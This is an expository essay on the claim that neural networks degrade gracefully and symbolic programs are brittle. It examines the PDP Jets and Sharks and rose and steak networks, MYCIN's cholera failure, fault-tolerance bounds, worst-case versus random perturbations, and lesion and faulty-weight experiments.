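# Graceful degradation in neural networks: the claim and the evidence of fragility

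## What was claimed for neural networks and against symbolic programs

Graceful degradation is a gradual fall in performance as damage, noise or unfamiliarity increases. Its opposite, brittleness, is a large loss of performance from a small change in a system, its input or its situation. In the 1980s the two terms became associated with two ways of building an intelligent machine: hand-written programs, whose behaviour people specify in code or rules, and neural networks, which are webs of simple processing elements that get most of their behaviour from training on examples. Advocates of neural networks claimed that networks degrade gracefully and that hand-written programs generally do not.

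The central text on the network side is *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), a two-volume collection by a research group that began at the University of California, San Diego. More than 25 years later, Rogers and McClelland wrote that its target was the symbol-processing approach, which then dominated the study of the mind and treats thought as the rule-governed manipulation of symbols. In the opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked why people were so much better than computers at seeing, remembering and understanding language. They granted that better software was part of the answer, but looked for the rest in the architecture of the brain. Today's image classifiers and language models are neural networks in the same sense, though far larger than any the group could run in 1986.

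### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of units and connections. A unit holds a number, its activation. A connection carries a signal from one unit to another and has a weight, which is also a number: through a positive weight an active unit pushes its neighbour's activation up, and through a negative weight it pushes it down. To find the input to a unit, multiply each sender's output by the weight of its connection, add up the products, and add any signal from outside the network:

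net input to unit *i* = Σⱼ (weight from *j* to *i* × output of *j*) + external input to *i*

What the network can do depends on its weights. Training sets them, usually by changing each weight a little after each example.

Rumelhart and McClelland's first volume contains a toy network small enough to check by hand. Four units represent the sight of an object and four represent its smell, and sixteen connections link every sight unit to every smell unit. The sight of a rose is the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and its smell is (−1, −1, +1, +1). The training rule, based on one that the psychologist D. O. Hebb proposed in 1949, changes each weight in proportion to the product of the activations at its two ends. After enough presentations, every weight is +0.25 or −0.25. When the network receives the sight of the rose again, each smell unit gets four contributions of size 0.25, all with the correct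 sign, and their sums exactly reproduce the smell of the rose.

The same sixteen connections can hold a second memory. A grilled steak looks like (−1, +1, −1, +1) and smells like (−1, +1, +1, −1). Train the network on both pairs, and each weight becomes the sum of a rose part and a steak part. Both smells still come out right, because the two sight patterns are uncorrelated and their effects do not mix. This is distributed representation: the storage of each item across many units and connections, each of which also helps to store other items. (The simple Hebb rule works only for uncorrelated patterns. Other training rules lift that restriction.)

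### The Jets and the Sharks

The opening chapter introduces graceful degradation with a different network, which McClelland had published five years earlier in *Retrieving General and Specific Information from Stored Knowledge of Specifics* (1981). The network stores information about 27 imaginary men in two gangs, 15 Jets and 12 Sharks. Each man has a name and five properties: his gang, age, schooling, marital status and criminal trade. The network has one unit for each property value and one for each man, and positive connections run both ways between a man's unit and the units for his properties. Negative connections run between units that exclude each other, such as "single" and "married", and between the units for the 27 men.

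The experimenter asks who is a Shark in his twenties by switching on the units for "Shark" and "20s". These send signals to the unit for every man who has either property. Only Ken has both, so his unit becomes more active than the others, suppresses them, and switches on the units for his name and remaining properties.

Now make the question a bad one. Ken is a single burglar in his twenties who finished high school. Suppose that a witness gets everything right except the schooling and says that he went to college. Ken's unit still receives signals from four of the five property units, and no other man's unit receives more than three. The negative connections turn this modest lead into a clear result. *Interactive Activation and Competition*, a chapter of McClelland's later handbook on such networks, gives the arithmetic for two rivals *a* and *b*, with outside inputs *e*ₐ and *e*ᵦ and mutual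 inhibition of strength γ:

net input to *a* = *e*ₐ − γ × activation of *b*

net input to *b* = *e*ᵦ − γ × activation of *a*

If *a* starts with slightly more input, it soon inhibits *b* more than *b* inhibits *a*, and the gap widens. This is called "the rich get richer" effect. In Ken's case, it helps the witness, and the network returns the right man.

McClelland and colleagues compare this with how a conventional computer finds records by their contents. A programmer can keep an index that lists, for every property, the men who have it. This works well when the question contains no mistakes, but with the witness's mistake, no name appears on all the relevant lists and the search finds no one. McClelland and colleagues concede that there are ways to recover from such errors, but say they lead to a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of alternatives to try grows unmanageably large.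 The network needs no special scheme for recovery, because recovery is a by-product of how it retrieves anything.

The concession arguably does not go far enough. A short conventional program could compare the witness's description with each of the 27 records, count the matching properties and print the name with the highest count. It would print Ken without a computational explosion. The rule "take the best match" is enough to find Ken, and a programmer can write it down as easily as a network can embody it. The network's advantage is that nobody had to think of the rule in advance.

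The chapter also says that errors in the question will not be fatal "unless they make the probe point to the wrong memory". The probe is the set of properties that the experimenter switches on. For example, Don, a Shark, is a married, college-educated burglar in his thirties. If the experimenter switches on "bookie" instead of "burglar", all five properties match another Shark, Ned. The network and the index would both return Ned, with nothing to mark the answer as a mistake.

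For every one of the 27 men in the table except Ken, a single wrong property can turn his description into a perfect description of somebody else. Don's description allows nine possible single errors. By a simple count of matching properties, two of them leave him the best match, five produce a tie with another man, and two (bookie and pusher) make another man the best match. An error drawn at random from the nine would retrieve a wrong man outright in two cases out of nine, and an error picked by someone who wants the network to fail would do so every time. This does not refute the 1986 claim. The 1986 chapter describes the model as oversimplified and a stepping stone, and with only five properties, many of the gangsters have similar descriptions. But how often a single error retrieves the wrong man depends on how many similar descriptions the memory holds and on who chooses the error, and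 the chapter does not discuss either.

### Poor input and damaged parts

The 1986 volumes claim that networks degrade gracefully when their own parts fail, as well as when an intact network is given a faulty question. The Jets and Sharks model cannot support the claim about failed parts, because it reserves one unit for each man. If Ken's unit is removed, nothing else links his name to his properties, so the network loses his record completely but keeps the other 26. Rumelhart and McClelland's volume describes the model as a special case for this reason.

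McClelland had tested a smaller kind of damage in 1981. Lance, a Jet, is a burglar, and McClelland deleted the connection between Lance's unit and "burglar" before activating the unit for Lance's name. Activation spread to Lance's other properties, then to the men who share them (John, Jim and George, all burglars), and then to "burglar", which settled at 0.64 out of a maximum of 1. The network had filled in the missing fact with a plausible value that happened to be correct. The result would have been the same if Lance had been a bookie, since no record of his trade remained. The unit for "divorced" also rose to 0.35, although Lance is married, because two of the men who resemble him are divorced.

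McClelland remarked that such blending can be good or bad. He could also prevent it by raising the inhibition between the men's units from 0.03 to 0.05. Lance's unit then suppressed the others, and the network, with the same damage, left his trade blank instead of supplying a plausible guess.

The passage on the rose and steak network claims graceful degradation under both degraded input and damage. It says that a missing or distorted element in the sight pattern weakens the output without changing its direction, and that removing whole units or random sets of connections has similar effects. The arithmetic supports this for the rose alone. Each connection supplies a quarter of a smell unit's activation, so losing one leaves the unit at 0.75 with the correct sign, losing two leaves it at 0.5, and only losing all four reduces its activation to zero.

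The network tolerates less error once it also stores the steak. If one element in the pattern for the sight of the rose has its sign reversed, a network that stores only the rose still produces the whole smell pattern at half strength. In the network that stores both, the same error brings two of the four smell units to exactly zero. All stored items use the same connections, so how much error the network can tolerate when recalling one item depends on what else it stores.

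In a later chapter of the first volume, Rumelhart and McClelland made the strongest form of the claim about damage. From studies of brain injury, they concluded that no single neuron seems essential to any mental process. As more neurons in a brain region die, performance gets worse gradually, roughly in proportion to the damage, with no critical point at which it collapses; they cited Alzheimer's disease as an example. They called this a natural characteristic of their networks and contrasted it with serial symbol-processing models, in which the failure of one step in a huge program can ruin the whole. They gave the example of a computer on which one instruction does not work. The fault has no effect until a program needs that instruction, and then the program fails.

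This evidence is mixed. The gradual decline occurs in brains, and the argument for artificial networks rests on their resemblance to brains. The broken computer is a thought experiment. The damage is also haphazard, because disease does not selectively destroy the neurons whose loss would hurt most, and the passage on the rose refers to random sets of connections. Neither passage makes a claim about deliberately targeted damage. An online textbook chapter, also titled *Parallel Distributed Processing*, uses "graceful degradation" for interference with units and connections, and lists robustness to noisy input as a separate property that networks also tend to have.

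### The charge against expert systems

The best-known complaint about the brittleness of hand-written programs came from people who built such programs and wanted to build more, not from advocates of neural networks. Their main product was the expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to cases in a narrow field such as diagnosing infections or repairing machinery.

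Edward Feigenbaum helped build Dendral, an early expert system that worked out molecular structures from laboratory measurements. He and Douglas Lenat argued that such programs succeed because of their specific knowledge rather than clever reasoning methods. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) estimate in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to become competent with 50 to 1,000 rules, and that about as many more take it much of the way to full expertise. Performance rises steeply with the first rules and then levels off.

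Expert systems have this limitation because their knowledge is narrow. Lenat and Feigenbaum described an expert system as highly competent until a case goes beyond what it knows, when it falls "precipitously" into complete incompetence. People have the same difficulty, they added, but human competence is much broader and declines more gracefully because people can fall back on layers of weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can go back to general electronics, then to the behaviour of electrical devices (turn it off and on), then to an analogy with water pipes (look for a leak), then to machines of any sort (smack it). An expert system has no such layers. A program for skin diseases, they suggested, might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body has measles.

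Lenat and Feigenbaum described the plateau without plotting performance against distance from the edge, and the spotted car is a hypothetical example ("might decide"). Their remedy was more hand-written knowledge: an enormous stock of common sense for programs to fall back on, and the ability to draw analogies from distant fields. They acknowledged that the evidence for this remedy was thinner than the evidence for the value of specific knowledge. Their discussion of brittleness does not mention neural networks. The cliff they described appears when a program meets a kind of case that nobody prepared it for, even though the program and the description of the case are both intact. It is therefore unrelated to broken instructions or smudged input.

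### Two weeks of tetracycline

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research and another believer in explicit rules, had made much the same complaint three years earlier. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually fail to recognise their own limitations. His example was a real program, MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. MYCIN asked about symptoms, suspected organisms and test results, matched the answers against its rules, and printed a recommended course of antibiotics. When physicians used it as its designers intended, it scored as well as specialists in bacterial disease and better than medical students, interns and practising doctors.

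However, if a user enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that, because cholera kills through diarrhoea, which needs to be treated first. McCarthy gave the case as an example of a program that has no information about its own limitations. In a separate passage, he listed the kinds of thing that MYCIN could hold information about, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death.

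MYCIN produced a normal recommendation in its normal format, and only a reader who already knew about cholera could tell that something was wrong. This differs from the popular picture of symbolic brittleness, in which a program crashes or prints an error message. McCarthy thought that a physician would know about cholera and would look elsewhere for how to treat the diarrhoea, so the danger depends on the user as well as the program.

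MYCIN could also fail visibly. Legionnaires' disease was understood only after the program was finished, and MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" when given the name of a bacterium that was not in its vocabulary. That reply was just as useless to the patient, but the doctor could tell from it that they needed to consult another source.

### Three questions for sorting the evidence

These examples illustrate different things, which is partly why they do not divide neatly into graceful networks and brittle programs. Three questions distinguish them.

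A disturbance may affect a system's parts (units, connections, lines of code), its input (a wrong word in a description, noise in an image), or its situation, when the parts and input are both in order but the case is unlike those the system was built or trained for. For a trained system, this third kind is called distribution shift, a difference between the data the model learned from and the data it is used on.

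Disturbances differ in how they are chosen. A random disturbance is damage or noise chosen without regard to its effect, so a test with it measures the typical case. A worst-case disturbance is the one that does the most harm within a fixed limit, such as one wrong property out of five, and somebody has to search for it. Inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model get them wrong are called adversarial examples. Natural disturbances, such as a new disease, fall between random and worst-case because nobody chooses them to do harm, but they are not evenly distributed either.

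A failure may be gradual or abrupt. The system may signal the failure with an error message, a blank or a refusal, or it may fail silently, producing a wrong output that looks normal and comes with no error signal.

| Case | What is disturbed | How it is chosen | How the failure looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose network, some connections removed | Parts | At random | Gradual: a weaker output with the correct sign |
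| Lance's missing connection | Parts | On purpose, as a demonstration | A silent guess, or a blank under stronger inhibition |
| Computer with one faulty instruction | Parts | Unspecified | Abrupt, once a program needs the instruction |
| Don described as a bookie | Input | By a search for harm | Abrupt and silent |
| MYCIN and cholera | Situation | On purpose, to expose a limit | Abrupt and silent |
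| MYCIN and Legionnaires' disease | Situation | By nature | Abrupt and announced |

The praise for networks concerns damaged parts and poor input, while the criticism of expert systems concerns unfamiliar situations. A network that still works after losing a tenth of its connections might fail outside its training data, and an expert system that fails abruptly at the edge of its field might tolerate the deletion of many rules. The 1986 volume does compare the two kinds of system under damage, with its example of a faulty instruction. Neither Lenat and Feigenbaum nor McCarthy asked how a network would handle an unfamiliar case, such as a patient with cholera.

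### Smooth averages and sudden failures

A measure of a network's output can also decline gradually while its answers change abruptly. If the signs of the sight elements are reversed one at a time in the network that knows only the rose, the strength of the smell units falls evenly. With no errors, each smell unit has the correct sign at strength 1. One error reduces the strength to 0.5, and two reduce it to zero. With three errors the strength is 0.5 again, but every sign is wrong, and with four the network produces the exact opposite of a rose at full strength. The underlying quantity falls in equal steps, but the signs are all right with zero or one error, absent with two, and all wrong with three or four.

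Suppose a network stores ten memories. The first leads its nearest rival by one point, the second by two, and so on up to ten. Each round of damage takes a point off every lead, and a memory comes out wrong once its lead is gone. Nine memories are right after one round, five after five rounds, and none after ten. The average accuracy falls in a straight line from 100 per cent to zero, which looks like graceful degradation, even though each memory goes from fully right to wrong in a single round.

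If all ten memories have the same lead of five points, the average stays at 100 per cent through four rounds and drops to zero in the fifth. The mechanism and the total damage needed to destroy a typical memory are the same as before. The first curve was smooth because the leads varied, so a smooth average curve is no evidence that any single answer fails gradually.

The leads shrink gradually in both cases, so a user who could see them would have some warning. Competition like that in the Jets and Sharks network reduces this warning, because it turns a narrow lead into a decisive one before the network outputs the name.

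## What theory predicts about redundancy and worst cases

The case for graceful degradation under damage is that each unit matters less when more units contribute to an output. Suppose that 100 units each add 0.01 to a score, and that a network answers "yes" whenever the score is above zero. If ten units fail, the score drops from 1.0 to 0.9, and the network still gives the right answer. Each smell unit in the rose network relied on only four connections, so each connection mattered more.

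That example is too favorable because all 100 units push the same way. Suppose 55 units vote +1 and 45 vote −1, so the right answer wins by a margin of ten. If ten units fail at random, on average 5.5 of them will be +1 units and 4.5 will be −1 units, and the margin will fall to nine, again a loss of one tenth. Chance typically shifts the result by about three votes either way. In roughly one of 600 trials, all ten failures hit +1 units and the margin disappears, but a person who chooses which ten units to remove can make that happen every time.

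### Why one fault can require three copies

In *Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets*, Phatak and Koren (1995) proved that feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, need at least threefold redundancy to survive any single fault, including the most harmful one. In their simulations, networks usually needed more.

If a network adds up the votes of identical groups of units, it needs three groups to tolerate a fault that leaves one stuck on the wrong answer. Suppose the correct vote is +1. With two groups, one stuck at −1 cancels the other, and the total is 0, which gives no answer. With three, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is still correct. Two groups are enough if the fault only silences one, because that lowers the total by 1 instead of 2 and leaves 1 + 0 = 1.

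The bound concerns a demanding guarantee, that the network survives every possible single fault. A network with no surplus units might survive 99 of its 100 possible single faults and look very robust in a test with random faults. Protecting it against the remaining fault as well requires at least threefold redundancy.

### The price of losing a unit

*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) shows that a network needs surplus units to tolerate the failure of even one. The paper treats a network as an approximation to a target function, where the task sets the largest acceptable error, ε. For any ε, there is a smallest number of units that can keep the error within ε, and a network of exactly that size cannot lose a unit and stay within the limit. If it could, a network with one fewer unit would have been enough.

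Real networks usually have more units than the minimum, partly because nobody knows what the minimum is. To calculate it, a designer would need the target function, and training data contain only examples of that function. Suppose, then, that an oversized network has a maximum error of ε′, which is smaller than the permitted ε. If the network has one layer of units between input and output, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that it stays within ε after losing any set of units up to this size:

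number of failed units ≤ (ε − ε′) / largest output weight

The numerator is the network's spare accuracy. The denominator, the largest weight, is the most that one unit can contribute, because each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. If the task allows an error of 0.10 and the network achieves 0.02, it can lose any eight units when its largest weight is 0.01, and any two when its largest weight is 0.04. When the largest weight is 0.10, losing even one unit may push the error above the limit.

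The total number of units does not appear in the formula. Surplus units help only if they make the network more accurate or let it spread its output over smaller weights, so adding a thousand units does not protect the network if one dominant unit remains. The bound is also tight, because if more units fail than it allows, the error can exceed ε when the failed units are those with the largest weights and the input drives them to full output.

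This formula assumes that failed units go silent. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also consider units that send arbitrary values. No network, however large, can tolerate even one such unit unless something limits the strength of its signal, because a sufficiently large wrong value outweighs everything else.

In a network with several layers, an error also passes through all the later layers. In the worst case, each later layer multiplies the error by its number of working units, its largest weight, and the steepest slope of the activation function (the function that turns a unit's net input into its activation). For a layer of 100 units with a largest weight of 0.1 and a slope of 0.25, the factor is 2.5, so three such layers make the error almost 16 times larger. This requires every weight to be at its maximum and every error to be in the same direction, which is very unlikely when damage is random.

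### Random failures

A later paper, *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019), considers random failures instead of the worst case. It assumes that each unit fails independently with a small probability *p*, and begins with two extreme networks. In the most robust network, *n* units contribute equally to the output, while in the least robust, one of the *n* units produces all of it.

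If *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is 100, the sturdy network loses 1 per cent of its output about one time in ten, and hardly ever loses more than 2 per cent. The frail network loses everything one time in 1,000 and nothing the rest of the time. The average loss is 0.1 per cent in both, but redundancy replaces a rare total failure with frequent small ones. The variance of the error falls from about *p* to about *p*/*n*.

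El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the variance also falls in proportion to 1/*n* in networks with many layers, under three assumptions:

- Failures are rare, with a probability of about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.
- Every layer has at least 100 or so units. A layer with too few becomes a single point of failure.
- The network is smooth. Neighbouring units compute similar things, and a wider version of the network has the same internal structure in finer grain.

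Smoothness is the hardest of these conditions to meet, since ordinary training does not guarantee it. The proof method also fails for ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero and is a very common activation function in modern networks.

Builders can add protection by running several copies of a network and taking the median output. With three copies, the median can be wrong only when at least two go wrong together. If each copy goes wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, that happens 2.8 per cent of the time. This does not protect against a bad input, because all three copies receive it and, being identical, make the same mistake.

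### Ten thousand small changes

A linear score is a weighted sum of features, like a unit's net input. If a score has 10,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and a disturbance can change each feature by at most 0.01, then changing one feature moves the score by at most 0.0001.

If each feature changes by the full 0.01 in a random direction, most of the movements cancel. The sum of *n* steps with random signs is typically about √*n* times the size of one step. If somebody chooses every sign to match the sign of the weight, nothing cancels and the steps simply add up:

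typical random change: √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01

worst-case change: 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0

The worst-case movement is 100 times the typical random movement, and 100 is the square root of the number of features. A margin of 0.5 would be 50 times the typical random movement, yet a worst-case disturbance could erase it by changing each feature by 0.005. Even choosing the right sign for just 55 per cent of the features moves the score by 0.1 on average, ten times the typical random movement.

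Whether a system should rely on fewer features depends on how informative each one is. Suppose that in a clear example every feature has a value of 1 in the direction that favours the right answer. A score that uses one feature with a weight of 1 is then 1, and changing that feature by 0.01 shifts the score by 1 per cent, whether the sign of the change is random or chosen to do harm. A score that uses 10,000 features with a weight of 0.01 each is 100. Changing every feature by 0.01 shifts this score by 1 per cent in the worst case, but typically by about 0.01 per cent if the signs are random. Using more features therefore makes the typical shift a hundred times smaller relative to the score and leaves the worst case unchanged.

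If the signal is weakened to 0.005 per feature, the 10,000-feature score is 0.5. Random changes are still far too small to overturn it, but the worst-case change does so easily. The one-feature score would also be vulnerable, but random changes would overturn it half the time, so a noise test would reveal this. Noise tests miss the vulnerability that arises when a decision adds up a great many cues, each weaker than the change an attacker can make to it.

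### From flat boundaries to curved ones

Neural networks are not linear, so the calculation does not automatically apply to them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it using the distance from an input to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. The smallest worst-case change is the shortest distance to that surface. Resistance to random noise is the distance to it along a randomly chosen direction.

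If the boundary is flat, the distance to it in a random direction is of the order of √*d* times the shortest distance, where *d* is the number of values in the input. A random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, so only about 1/√*d* of each step leads towards it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, which gives a ratio of about 388.

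A curved boundary can break this ratio by bending back and crossing the random path early. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the ratio still holds if the boundary is smooth and curves very little. They measure curvature by the largest ball that can touch the boundary at a given point without crossing it. A larger ball means a flatter boundary. The proof requires the ball's radius, at every point of the boundary, to be more than 5*d* times the shortest distance from the input to the boundary, which is more than 50,000 times that distance for 10,000 features. Even then, the ratio holds only with high probability, and the constants in the bound are loose for a single random direction. Fawzi and colleagues reported that their estimates fitted the leading image networks of 2016 well. The theorem also applies to today's networks if their boundaries are flat enough, which can only be established by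 measurement.

They also considered an attacker who can use only *m* randomly chosen directions but can combine them in the worst possible way. This attacker needs a change √(*d*/*m*) times the smallest possible one. With 10,000 features and 100 directions, that is ten times the smallest change, compared with 100 times for random noise, so control over 1 per cent of the directions removes most of the protection.

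These proofs don't depend on training. A hand-written formula that adds up thousands of small terms has the same gap between random and worst-case changes. Neural networks are more vulnerable to worst-case changes in practice if they use more weak cues than people would write into a program, but the theorems don't establish whether they do.

### Does damage resistance count against symbols?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a broader objection to the redundancy argument. Their paper *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988) defended symbolic theories of the mind against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. They accepted that brains usually lose function gradually as damage increases. But they thought this was a fact about the brain's physical construction and had no bearing on whether thought consists of rules operating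 on symbols.

A symbolic theory specifies the symbols and the rules, but not where in the machine each symbol is stored. A memory that spreads every symbol over a wide physical area would survive local damage, and Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that even the ferrite-core memories of early computers did this. Conversely, the units of a network are mathematical entities, so storing an item across 100 of them does not protect it from local damage if all 100 occupy the same tiny piece of hardware.

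Most neural networks now in use run on ordinary computers, where one broken machine can disable every unit it hosts. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assume that units fail independently, which suits experimental chips in which each neuron is a separate device. For a network on a single machine, they note that engineers can run replicas on several machines. That remedy works equally well for a hand-written program.

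Fodor and Pylyshyn were less dismissive of the complaint that symbolic programs stop working when a case fits none of their rules. They replied that a rule can be active to a degree, depending on how closely its conditions are met, and that practical expert systems already weighed their rules by probability. They allowed that existing symbolic models perhaps did fail badly, but suggested this might be because the models were not very intelligent and had nothing else to try once a few methods had failed. (Lenat and Feigenbaum had made a similar diagnosis a year earlier.) They added that existing connectionist models failed just as gracelessly, and cited a model by McClelland and Kawamoto, which they said behaved unnaturally when given incomplete information.

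### The connectionist reply

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They argued that graceful degradation requires a network to give similar items similar codes, and that physical spread alone is not enough. If the code for "peach" is 1111 and the code for "apricot" is 1110, damage that flips the last digit of "peach" makes the system retrieve "apricot", a similar fruit. If a programmer had instead assigned 1110 to "hammer", the same damage would make the system retrieve "hammer". People with brain damage often make the first kind of mistake, and a theory of the mind should explain why.

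This is a good answer as psychology but a weaker one as engineering, because a programmer can also give similar items similar codes, and because "apricot" is still wrong, even though it looks right. Conventional error-correcting codes instead keep the codes for all items far apart. If every digit of "peach" is written three times, a majority vote restores the exact word after any single flipped digit. Enough further damage causes abrupt failure, but up to that limit the output does not degrade at all.

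Chater and Oaksford also argued that each element of a network's output depends on the entire input, so slightly distorting the input only slightly distorts the output. The 10,000-feature score is a counterexample if "slight" means a small change to each feature. Their claim holds for typical distortions, but not for one aligned with the weights.

Their other complaint was that Fodor and Pylyshyn had only said what symbolic systems could do in principle. They argued that if it were easy to build a symbolic system that tolerated damage and noise, programmers would already be running Prolog, a logic-based programming language, on one. This put the burden on defenders of symbolic systems to build one, but it did not show that doing so was impossible.

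Recent evidence suggests that the two sides may have been describing the same systems at different levels. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lists of numbers inside a network implicitly encode symbolic structures. Their candidate encoding pairs each word with a role, such as "cats" with "subject" and "dogs" with "object" in "cats chase dogs". Each word and each role has its own list of numbers. The encoding multiplies every number for a word by every number for its role, adds up the resulting grids for all the pairs, and then applies a linear transformation. Without the roles, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same sum.

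McCoy and colleagues replaced networks' internal encodings with the output of this equation, and the networks' behaviour changed little. They found such structure in seven language models and could also edit it. When they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's in the encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as though the input had described a clever lawyer.

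The multiplication and addition are the same as in the rose and steak network, where each weight was a sum of products from two memories. A network can therefore hold symbolic structures in distributed form, which fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's suggestion that connectionism might best serve as a theory of how symbolic systems are implemented. If so, any graceful degradation would be a benefit of the neural implementation, and evidence of it would not count against a symbolic account of what the network computes.

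## Experiments that damage the network itself

Anyone with a trained network can test the claim about damage by removing or corrupting some of its parts and measuring what it can still do. Psychologists did this to model brain injury. Engineers did it because they hoped neural chips would survive faulty components, and security researchers later did it to see how much harm a single fault can cause. Their results look contradictory, mostly because they damaged networks in different ways.

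### A reading network with lesions

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an Attractor Network*, trained a network to map the spellings of 40 short words to their meanings, represented as patterns of semantic features. They then removed connections or units, or added noise to the weights, and recorded which word's meaning the damaged network's output most resembled.

The study modelled deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. Its defining symptom is the semantic error, such as reading "river" as "ocean" (Plaut and Shallice, 1993, *Deep Dyslexia*). Almost all known patients also make visual errors, confusing words that look alike, and nobody had a good explanation of why the two occur together. The damaged network made both kinds of error. Heavier damage produced more errors, as one would expect, but the study was mainly concerned with the kind of error.

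The network is recurrent, which means that signals can loop back, and it settles on a meaning over several steps. Training gives it attractors, which are stable patterns that nearby patterns drift towards. In the intact network, the spelling "river" puts the units into a state that drifts to the meaning of "river". Damage moves the borders between the regions that lead to different meanings, so the same starting state may now lie on the "ocean" side of a border. If it does, the network settles on "ocean" as firmly as it used to settle on "river".

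This working model shows the ten-memories pattern from the first section, with a word's distance from the border taking the place of a memory's lead. The wrong answer is still a silent failure, although it is usually related to the right one, as Chater and Oaksford's "apricot" argument requires.

*Parallel Distributed Processing* treated a network's responses to damage and to poor input as two cases of one property. A later study, *Attractor dynamics in word recognition*, supports this for reading networks. It reports that such a network makes the same mixture of semantic and visual errors whether the experimenter damages it or gives it degraded words. Healthy people also make this mixture of errors when they have to recognise degraded words.

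However, Guest and her co-authors warned in 2020 that the effect of simulated damage in lesion studies can depend on how the modeller implements it and on fairly subtle details of the training data. A network may tolerate losing a connection better than having noise added to it, or the reverse.

### Engineers find critical weights

A chip that still works when a few components are faulty is cheaper to make and lasts longer where nobody can repair it. Many engineers assumed, by analogy with the brain, that neural networks would automatically tolerate such faults. In *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, Segee (1992) quoted a typical statement of this belief from 1991 and called it "simply not true".

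Segee trained networks with one input, one output and 100 hidden units (units between input and output) to reproduce a sine curve. The training data were 30 evenly spaced points on the curve for inputs from −6 to 6, which covers just under two full waves. Segee found that losing a single weight could ruin the learned curve, even though one would expect 100 units to leave plenty of spare capacity.

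The number of units turned out to matter less than how much each one contributes to the output. In some networks, a few units contribute most of it. In others, two units make large contributions of opposite sign that nearly cancel. Suppose one unit adds 50 and another adds −49.5. Together they contribute 0.5, a sensible value for a curve that stays between −1 and 1. If the second unit fails, the contribution jumps to 50. Ordinary training doesn't prevent such pairs, because the training error depends only on the total. Segee used the term "critical weights" for weights whose loss destroys performance, and found that they form during training.

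Segee also explained why other researchers could miss critical weights. A few of them hardly affect the average loss from random deletions. Adding a thousand units that do nothing even improves that average, because most deletions then hit useless parts. He preferred to report the most damaging single fault.

Finding the most harmful combination of several faults requires many more tests. A network with 50 weights has 19,600 possible combinations of three faults and almost 100 million of seven. Segee therefore searched step by step, deleting the most harmful single weight, then the most harmful of the remaining 49, and so on. Three steps take 147 tests instead of 19,600. The search can miss weights that are harmless to delete individually but cause severe damage when deleted together, so it may underestimate the worst-case damage.

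Segee found radial basis function networks far more tolerant of damage than the standard design. Each unit in these networks responds mainly to inputs near its own centre, so losing one mostly damages one stretch of the curve. Segee also switched off random units now and then during training, so that the network learned to work without them. After this training, removing any single weight from the radial basis network did not reduce its accuracy, and some deletions improved it.

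### Why the task matters

Segee's networks had to output an exact number at every point, and any fault changes that number. A classifier still gives the right answer as long as the correct class has the highest score. If damage lowers that score from 1.0 to 0.8 and the runner-up scores 0.3, the classifier's answer does not change, but a network that should output 1.0 and now outputs 0.8 is off by a fifth. Classifiers therefore tend to look more fault-tolerant in tests, even when the internal damage is the same.

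In *Determining and Improving the Fault Tolerance of Multilayer Perceptrons in a Pattern-Recognition Application*, Emmerson and Damper (1993) found some graceful degradation in the classifiers they tested. Networks with a hidden layer tolerated damage better than a network without one. Contrary to their expectation, adding more hidden units did not increase tolerance, and an excess even seemed to be a liability. The extra units helped only after they applied an additional procedure to spread the work across them.

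Phatak and Koren's simulations, published two years later, help to reconcile these findings. Their networks tolerated most single faults without any added redundancy and degraded gracefully. The first extra copy of the hidden units helped most, and later copies helped less. Only guaranteed tolerance of every possible single fault required a lot of redundancy. The results give fair support both to advocates of neural networks, because the networks tolerated most faults, and to Segee, because there were exceptions.

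### Lost weights and stuck weights

Broken hardware can cause worse faults than a missing weight. For example, a memory cell may get stuck at its largest value, and the connection then sends a strong false signal instead of none.

*Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks* (Carter, Rudolph and Nucci, 1989) examined how generalisation affects fault tolerance in a CMAC (Cerebellar Model Arithmetic Computer). In a CMAC, every input activates a fixed number of weights, *C*, and the output is their sum. With a larger *C*, neighbouring inputs share more weights, so the network generalises more. More generalisation made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to saturated ones, which are stuck at the maximum.

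A rough calculation gives the same result. Suppose the correct output is 1 everywhere, so each of the *C* active weights supplies 1/*C*. Suppose also that each weight contributes to the output for *C* neighbouring inputs, and let *M* be the largest value a weight can take.

total squared error from a lost weight = *C* × (1/*C*)² = 1/*C*

total squared error from a stuck weight = *C* × (*M* − 1/*C*)²

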